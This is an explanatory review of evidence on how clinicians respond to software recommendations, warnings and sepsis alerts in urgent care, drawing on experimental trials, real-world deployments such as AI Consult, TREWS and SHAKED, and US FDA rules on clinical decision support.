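Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with plain data. But groups of eight are very small, and the highlights may have misled pilots as well. The system used red to mark slightly wet runways at other airports. Several pilots found the colour hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe.

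The pilots had plenty of time in this scenario. In a more urgent one, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had seen the highlights during normal flight and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who only got the recommendation. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but there is a plausible reason for it. Many pilots in the faster group had already picked an airport in case of an emergency, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan, while the others had to check it first.

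A hospital could do something similar by displaying a patient's data as soon as he arrives. The doctor treating the man with pneumonia would then know about the two litres of fluid and his weak heart before seeing any recommendation.

Software can also show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach called *evaluative AI*. For this man, low blood pressure might appear as evidence for more fluid, and heart failure as evidence against it. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people who used such a system were more accurate and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject correct advice. However, a doctor would need time to weigh the evidence, and would find this easier with two treatments than with 25 combinations of doses.

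### Does a warning work better than a recommendation?

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* is the only one of the three main experiments to include a treatment warning. The software compared each patient with sepsis to 100 similar past patients. It calculated the death rate among them after each of 12 treatments (four fluid options combined with three vasopressor options) and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate.

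The researchers first tested this advice on the records of 6,928 other patients. They used importance sampling to score it on a scale that gave 15 points for survival and subtracted 15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ function. The software's choices scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual treatment (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). But its choices scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors' for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems (interval −6.24 to 1.38), and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely.

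These intervals are too wide to show that the software was worse than doctors in complex cases. But its advantage was significantly smaller in those cases than in simpler ones, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have overestimated the software's value for the patients whose doctors most needed help. Severity alone didn't explain the smaller advantage, because among patients with severe organ failure the software scored 2.37 points higher than the doctors, close to its overall advantage.

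The researchers then tested the advice on 228 critical care physicians, using six complex cases based on real patients. Each physician saw four to six of the cases and chose from 14 to 16 treatments for each. A panel of five experts had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the software's advice. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if no other treatment for that patient was rated higher.

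The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider (all with low death rates), or one to three options to avoid (those with the highest death rates). Each physician also treated one randomly chosen patient without advice, as the comparison in the first row below.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
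|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better choices with a recommendation than with a warning (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12). After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. The recommendation came closest to a significant improvement, with an odds ratio of 1.69.

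The evidence for recommendations is weaker than the gap between 56.3% and 42.9% suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers planned to analyse the full ratings from 1 to 7, but they later switched to counting optimal choices because the results were easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, recommendations still did better than warnings, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, with a threshold of 0.05).

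### Why the warnings did so little

A warning can only help physicians who would otherwise choose a dangerous treatment. In three of the six cases, the warnings were reasonable but had almost nothing to prevent, because physicians without advice chose a treatment on the warning list only 5.2% of the time. The warning lowered that to 5.0%. In the other three cases, the software steered physicians away from a good treatment, cutting the share who chose a listed treatment from 15.5% to 4.1%.

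A recommendation could improve many more decisions than a warning about dangerous treatments. Without advice, physicians missed an optimal treatment in about 53 of every 100 decisions, and a perfect recommendation could have corrected all of them. If physicians would choose a dangerous treatment in only five of every 100 decisions, a perfect warning could change only those five. Those five changes might still do more good than many small improvements in dose if they prevented deaths.

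Counting optimal choices may also understate the value of warnings, which are meant to prevent the worst treatment rather than find the best one. The 1-to-7 ratings account for avoided harm, but they showed no benefit from warnings either. The odds ratio for a higher rating with a warning, compared with no advice, was 0.83 (interval 0.62 to 1.13).

These results are evidence against this software's warnings in complex sepsis. The software flagged treatments with high death rates among similar patients, and confounding may explain some of those rates. Warnings based on established contraindications don't have this problem, so the results shouldn't discourage a hospital from warning about a penicillin allergy.

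The warnings also failed to suggest what to do instead. Twenty-three of the physicians who saw them wrote that it would be more helpful to know what to do than what not to do. A warning could list some alternatives, though this would make it more prescriptive.

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, tested whether the number of alternatives offered affects what physicians choose. In one of their two written cases, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid. When the doctor began the order, an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. With one alternative, 30.5% of physicians switched to it. With two, three or four, 56.4% switched to one of them. If physicians had been choosing at random, longer lists would have led more of them to switch, but four alternatives worked no better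 than two.

The experiment didn't involve an emergency, and because every physician saw the alert, it doesn't show whether the alert was better than none. It suggests that a warning about an opioid might work better with a second alternative. Yet in the sepsis experiment, listing several options didn't help. The alternatives to oxycodone were all anti-inflammatory drugs, so a doctor could decide against the opioid and then pick one. The sepsis lists sometimes contained opposing plans, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". For the man with pneumonia, a warning to avoid another litre of fluid would be more useful with two suitable doses of vasopressor than with a choice between giving fluid and removing it.

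### Recommendations as a reason to think again

The sepsis physicians who saw a recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the recommendation itself was optimal only about 32% of the time, so they must not always have accepted it. Many adjusted it, which the researchers call advice adaptation. For a woman with a kidney infection, low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs, the software could not recommend a plan that depended on her response to treatment. But physicians were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to wait and see whether she needed a vasopressor with the recommendation than without advice.

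One explanation is that an unexpected recommendation makes a doctor question her own plan. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than those in the other groups to report second-guessing themselves. Seven physicians wrote that the software had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a recommendation. This is suggestive, but comments from seven of the 228 participants can't show that questioning their own plans led physicians to better decisions.

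The doctors may also have been lucky in where the poor recommendations fell. Moving part of the way towards a recommendation helps if the best treatment lies between the recommendation and the doctor's first plan, or just beside the recommendation. In these six cases, treatments next to a poor recommendation were often optimal, but this need not be true of other patients. If the software recommended far too much fluid for a man with a weak heart, a doctor who compromised would also give him too much.

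The trauma experiment shows more clearly how clinicians change their minds, because they often answered before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, they corrected the answer in 15 of 66 cases (23%). When a wrong recommendation followed a correct answer, they switched to the wrong answer in 2 of 31 cases (6%). The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with appropriate reliance. One emergency doctor said that a recommendation that differed from their own plan was useful even if it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

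Others found disagreement harder to handle. One surgeon found it "discomfiting", and an emergency doctor changed some answers without being sure the new ones were correct. Doctors often change their minds when they see the software's dose after choosing their own. In the simulated ward where Festor and colleagues tested safe and unsafe advice, doctors changed their dose of fluid or vasopressor in 46% of trials.

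Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed a system to encourage this kind of second look. They randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own diagnosis. For the second group, the model also commented on where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the model's opinion.

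Seeing the comparison improved the second group's final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. That is a good balance, but these physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case. The researchers also saw signs that the physician's answer had influenced the model's assessment, although they had instructed it to assess the case independently first. A second opinion influenced by the first may reassure a doctor who has made a mistake. In an emergency, it would be safer to send the software only the patient's data, without the doctor's plan.

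Other kinds of information can also prompt doctors to reconsider. In an earlier study of sepsis, Sivaraman and colleagues found that many doctors second-guessed their first choice when they saw what other doctors had done. Doctors may find such a prompt easier to ignore than a recommendation if it is wrong, but busy doctors may also ignore useful prompts.

### Why the results point in different directions

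The three experiments asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| | Mental health crises | Injured children | Complex sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Medical help or police | Whether each of two treatments was needed | One of 14–16 treatments |
| Fault in the advice | Bias by race and religion | 3 of 12 recommendations wrong | Usually not the best treatment |
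| Measure of success | Equal treatment | Right decisions | Treatments that experts rated highest |
| Time limit | None | Length of the report plus 30 seconds | None |
| Main result | Flags caused less bias than recommendations | Information with recommendations beat no support | Recommendations beat warnings |

None of the three experiments compared a recommendation alone with information alone. The trauma experiment added the recommendation to the information. In the other two, every form of advice included the software's assessment of the patient or the treatments.

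The type of error probably matters most. A doctor may notice that a dose of fluid is too high for a patient with a weak heart. She can't tell from one call that the software suggests calling the police more often for Black men, because each suggestion may seem reasonable and the pattern appears only across many calls. The same would be true of a sepsis program that underestimated risk in people taking beta-blockers. Experts can protect patients from mistakes they can recognise, but developers have to look for hidden patterns before a hospital uses the software.

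A poor recommendation also does less damage when a doctor has more than two options, because she can correct part of it. A doctor choosing doses can accept the recommended vasopressor dose, reduce the fluid and check the patient again in ten minutes, whereas someone choosing between medical help and the police can only accept or reject the recommendation.

Expertise may also explain some of the difference. In the sepsis experiment, 78% of the physicians rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis, and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. They knew enough to improve a bad plan. The clinicians in the hotline experiment were making a decision that was only partly medical, so their training may have been less relevant. A junior doctor alone at night might respond to a sepsis recommendation more like the hotline clinicians did. This is unconfirmed, because none of the experiments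 compared experts and beginners on the same sepsis cases.

### When should software name a treatment?

The main argument for a recommendation is that the doctor has to choose a treatment, and a recommendation names one. It takes seconds to read and can suggest a treatment she hadn't considered. If she sees only a flag such as "high risk of death" or a list of dangerous doses, she still has to work out what to do or find a safe dose. If the software is usually better than the doctor, she will make many avoidable mistakes by ignoring it. In the trauma experiment, clinicians fell short of the 75% accuracy they would have reached by following all the advice.

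The main argument against recommendations is that they also spread the software's mistakes more effectively than information alone. The hotline experiment shows this most clearly, because people who treated the men equally on their own became biased when they saw biased recommendations. Recommendations can also cause anchoring, and in a team they may make it harder for a junior member to object. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment feared that ignoring the software would cause distrust among colleagues.

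For the man with pneumonia, the evidence favours displaying his data from the start and adding a recommendation once his doctor has a plan. The recommendation would need to come from software tested on patients with heart failure, and she would need to be free to follow only part of it. Without such testing, displaying the data alone would be safer. A warning would be worth adding if a treatment was clearly dangerous for him and a hurried doctor might choose it.

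None of the three experiments tested a treatment warning under time pressure, when doctors might be more likely to make a dangerous choice. Such an experiment would need either cases that mislead many doctors or a large number of decisions. If 5% of doctors would choose the dangerous treatment without the warning, researchers would need about 900 decisions with the warning and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halved that share. If 30% would choose it, they would need about 120 decisions in each group.

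## What happened when warnings and recommendations reached real patients?

Hospitals have used drug-safety warnings, mostly based on written rules, for much longer than software that recommends treatments, so researchers know more about how doctors respond to the warnings. A doctor who sees a warning can change the order or override the warning by going ahead anyway. In most hospitals that have measured overrides, doctors override more warnings than they follow.

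### How often doctors override warnings

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates for alerts ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many studies, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
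|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors who overrode warnings most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug safely before. These can be good reasons, especially for an allergy warning based on an old or mistaken entry. But in two intensive care studies that began in 2016, reviewers judged 0% of overrides of drug-interaction warnings appropriate in one and 82% in the other, so the result depends heavily on which warnings a hospital uses and how reviewers judge the overrides.

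In a 2018 study summarised by Harvard RMF, an insurer for Harvard's hospitals, about four in five overrides of warnings in intensive care were appropriate. The inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

Like an acceptance rate, an override rate doesn't show whether doctors responded correctly to the warnings. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) investigated this in a Seoul emergency department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. The department's software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 drug orders, each as a line of text that doctors could ignore without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 of the alerts against the patients' records.

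| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was inappropriate | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, but only 7% of the alerts were appropriate. Excluding the six unclear cases, the odds of a doctor following an alert were about 37 times higher when it was appropriate. The doctors could tell appropriate alerts from inappropriate ones, but they still overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts.

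The 7% doesn't apply to all of the department's alerts. Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, and they left out drug interactions. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often before they discussed the cases.

Their review showed that computer logs can undercount overrides. The software recorded doctors as having obeyed 182 of the 382 alerts, but in at least 155 of those 182 cases, the same patient got the same prescription again within 48 hours. A hospital that relied on the log would have thought its warnings far more effective than they were.

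### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate warning is usually wrong if the danger is rare. Suppose 1 order in 100 is dangerous. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous orders, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 orders:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
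| Safe orders | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 warnings, 90 (about 15%) are correct. A doctor who overrode every warning without reading it would be right about 85% of the time, but all 100 dangerous orders would go through.

Making the software catch more of the dangerous orders would do little to raise the share of warnings that are right. Even with a sensitivity of 100%, only 17% would be right. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 495 to 99, and 48% of the warnings would be right. Checking only high-risk orders also helps. If 1 in 10 of the orders checked were dangerous, 67% of the original software's warnings would be right.

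Doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings tend to ignore the important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. Less sensitive software can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose the original software catches 90 of 100 dangerous orders and raises 495 false alarms. If doctors act on 40% of the correct warnings, they stop 36 dangerous orders. A less sensitive version catches only 70 of the 100 but raises 99 false alarms. If doctors now act on 80% of the correct warnings, they stop 56 dangerous orders.

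### Warnings that are hard to override

Hospitals can also make warnings harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of mistake, so some of the gap may reflect how serious the mistakes were. The percentages also don't show whether stopping a prescription helped the patient.

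In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial concerning warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians prescribed the combination anyway (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

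The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to either the usual phone call or a pop-up window that blocked the order. The window described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

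Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of the 194 pop-ups, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered one. An order counted as abandoned if the clinician did not enter it again within ten minutes. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

However, four of the 52 patients involved in the pop-ups, about 1 in 13, missed or waited for treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got preventive doses of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the pop-up to the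 comparison group.

The trial's main measure counted any abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after getting both drugs. The trial gives strong evidence that a near-compulsory warning changes prescribing, but it can't show whether patients were better off.

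Delays would be more dangerous in septic shock. If software blocked another litre of fluid for the man with pneumonia and his doctor had to phone a pharmacist, his blood pressure could collapse during the call. A hard block makes sense in an emergency only when the treatment is almost never right. Even then, the doctor needs a way to override the block within seconds.

### AI Consult: fewer mistakes in the notes

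Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions during visits. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and aren't physicians. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The alerts include a reason and a suggested action, so they are both warnings and recommendations.

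*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool during the main study period.

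| Type of error | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 32% | 22–41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

At first the alerts had little effect. The software also ran in the background for a comparison group of clinicians who couldn't see its output, and in both groups 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. This suggests that management affected reliance as much as the quality of the advice did, although the technical improvements may explain part of the change.

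The timing of the alerts also mattered. In early tests, the software checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse, so Penda moved the checks earlier. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at length, because clinicians needed the feedback within seconds.

A clinician who took a green tick as proof of good treatment would have missed many errors. The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68.1% of those that ended in red.

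The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged the notes and not the patients. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and a well-documented decision can look better than an equally good one recorded in less detail. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

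Patients in both groups reported similar results. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

Reviewers thought that following the tool's alerts might have prevented two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool. It was running unseen in the background and had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the group whose clinicians did have access. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the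 clinician saw them.

### AI Consult: no clear change in patients' recovery

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a version of the tool with patients' recovery as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

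| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). It is below 1 even though the tool group had slightly more failures, because the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The split between groups varied by clinic, with one supplying 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the comparison group, and another supplying 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the tool group, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

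After adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit is still possible.

As in the earlier study, the tool seemed to improve clinicians' decisions. Independent physicians were more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when clinicians had used the tool.

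### How both AI Consult results can be true

Most people who visit a clinic recover even if their treatment isn't ideal. Going by the 2025 figures, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone felt no better. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, for example, but the patient will usually recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial researcher Alastair Denniston makes a similar point about conditions that get better on their own.

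The trial was also too small to detect a benefit as small as the one seen in the notes. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that with 80% probability would take more than 40,000 patients in each group, even without allowing for similarities between patients who see the same clinician. A 13% reduction is well within the trial's interval.

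Clinicians in the trial also did not fully follow much of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. However, 42 of the alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following every alert would have introduced new mistakes.

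The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study and remembered what they learned. In that study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had started to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared.

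Neither study shows how well the tool would work in emergencies. Both took place in primary care, and the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Better decisions might save more lives in septic shock than in primary care, because a wrong dose can kill within hours. But a doctor in an emergency would have less time to write the notes that the alerts depend on and to read the alerts.

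### Prompts during trauma care

*Trauma Resuscitation Errors and Computer-Assisted Decision Support* (Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues, 2011) reported a trial of treatment prompts in real emergencies. During the first 30 minutes of care for severely injured adults, software prompted the team with the next step from standard treatment protocols. The researchers randomly assigned patients to care with or without the prompts and used video recordings to count how often teams departed from the protocols.

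Teams averaged 2.13 errors per patient with the prompts and 2.30 without them. That is about 7% fewer, or one error avoided for every six patients. The teams faced a critical decision about every 72 seconds, so the trial shows that people can use prompts even when they are very busy.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that easier cases explain the result. But the trial defined errors as departures from the software's protocols, so it partly measured whether teams followed the prompts, and even a justified departure would have counted as an error. The software also applied written rules, so the result doesn't show that doses recommended by a model trained on patient records would be safe.

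### TREWS and other sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to raise a descriptive flag when a patient may have sepsis. A clinician then confirms or dismisses the suspicion. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of use at five American hospitals, where the system screened 469,419 visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours.

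Most alerts get far less attention. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the greater attention to TREWS alerts to the close involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in designing the system, but notes that the two systems differed in too many ways to identify a single cause. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith reports that the developers also credited clinicians' ability to see which factors had triggered each alert.

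False alarms were still common. Smith reports that researchers later identified 9,805 cases of sepsis, about 2% of the visits, and that TREWS had flagged 82% of those cases. About 8,000 of the 31,591 alerts were therefore correct, or one in four. Clinicians confirmed a higher share, 38% of the alerts they evaluated, perhaps because they defined sepsis more broadly than the researchers did. By either measure, most alerts were for patients without sepsis, yet clinicians kept evaluating them. Because sepsis kills so quickly, a false alarm rate that would be intolerable for routine prescriptions may be acceptable.

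At the hospital where the developers studied clinicians' experiences, they also responded to clinicians' feedback by making TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This probably reduced false alarms, but delayed some alerts until many clinicians would already want to start antibiotics.

Patients did better when clinicians confirmed alerts quickly. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than when clinicians confirmed it later, dismissed it or didn't respond. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1).

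However, nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so confounding may explain some of the difference. For example, clinicians may take longer to confirm sepsis in patients with vague symptoms, who may also be more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the records may not include a clinician's reasons for responding slowly.

The comparison also doesn't show how patients would have done without TREWS, because it divides them by how clinicians responded to the alert. If a doctor already suspected sepsis and was about to order antibiotics, she could confirm the alert at once, and the patient would count as a success for prompt confirmation. The high evaluation rate is good evidence that clinicians were willing to engage with the system, but weaker evidence that it saved lives.

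*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand. When staff had the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster antibiotics probably help these patients, but an alert could also lead staff to give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

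*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). If 14 of every 100 patients would die without alerts, a reduction of that size would mean about 11 deaths. Admissions to intensive care did not clearly fall. Hospitals often introduce alerts together with staff training and new treatment protocols, so comparing death rates before and after can't show how much the software contributed.

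### SHAKED: accurate advice that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a newer system that uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments in the emergency department of Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week evaluation, published in Nature Medicine, that followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units, only one of which had the software.

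| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that experts judged clinically appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events found | None |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Time for a specialist consultation | 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, possibly by chance (p = 0.077) |
| Use of the software by physicians | Fell from 68% to 30% |

The odds that a physician would open the software also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. If tired doctors make more mistakes, this drop in use would come when they most needed the software.

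Yesil attributes the loss of users to fatigue, but the evidence is indirect. Doctors may instead have been busier later in their shifts, or may already have decided how to treat their remaining patients. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, since doctors start each new shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the software could help with. The odds that they opened it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it.

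The fall in use also doesn't prove that doctors distrusted SHAKED, since a doctor may believe the advice is good and still not think it worth a minute of her time. To find out why use fell, researchers would have to ask doctors why they didn't open SHAKED, and record what they did with its advice when they did open it. AI Consult avoids part of this problem because it runs automatically. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. But an automatic system has to interrupt clinicians to get their attention, which can cause alert fatigue.

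The safety results are reassuring but limited. If experts find one inappropriate output in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with SHAKED, finding no adverse events would not rule out a true rate of about 1 in 400.

Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists what appears to be the same study as observational, with length of stay as the main outcome. The comparison between units could hide a benefit or show a false one if one unit had sicker patients or more experienced doctors. Length of stay is also a poor measure of whether patients got the right treatment, because a doctor who follows good advice to order another test may keep the patient longer.

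The system's developers described larger benefits in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (July 2026). They said six months of use had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Those figures may cover different patients and parts of the visit from the four-week evaluation, but that evaluation had a comparison group and found no difference in length of stay.

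## Who is responsible for urgent decisions made with software, and what do regulators require?

When advice from software contributes to a death, the blame could fall on the doctor who followed it, the hospital that installed the software or the company that built it. Regulators decide what a company must do before it sells the software. In the United States, these requirements depend partly on how urgent the decision is.

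### Four conditions in American law

In December 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. A company can sell this software without following the rules for devices if it meets four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory testing devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
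2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but companies use it to judge whether the agency will treat their software as a device.

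Much emergency software does not meet the condition on signals and patterns. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but it treats hourly measurements of heart rate and oxygen as a pattern. A program that tracked the blood pressure of the man with pneumonia every few minutes would probably count as a device, whatever advice it gave.

The FDA accepts software that recommends a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single specific instruction. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such a program is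 still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

### How urgency changes the rules

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the condition about independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for one. In 2022, the agency had instead considered urgency under the condition about recommendations. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm this change in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

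The agency's new leniency applies only to software that meets every condition except the one about recommendations. Software that makes urgent recommendations also fails the condition about independent review, so it doesn't qualify, even when only one treatment is suitable.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack | The same risk in the next 24 hours |
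| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, used to guide immediate care |

In the cardiovascular example, both programs can use the same information about weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and they differ only in the time period their predictions cover.

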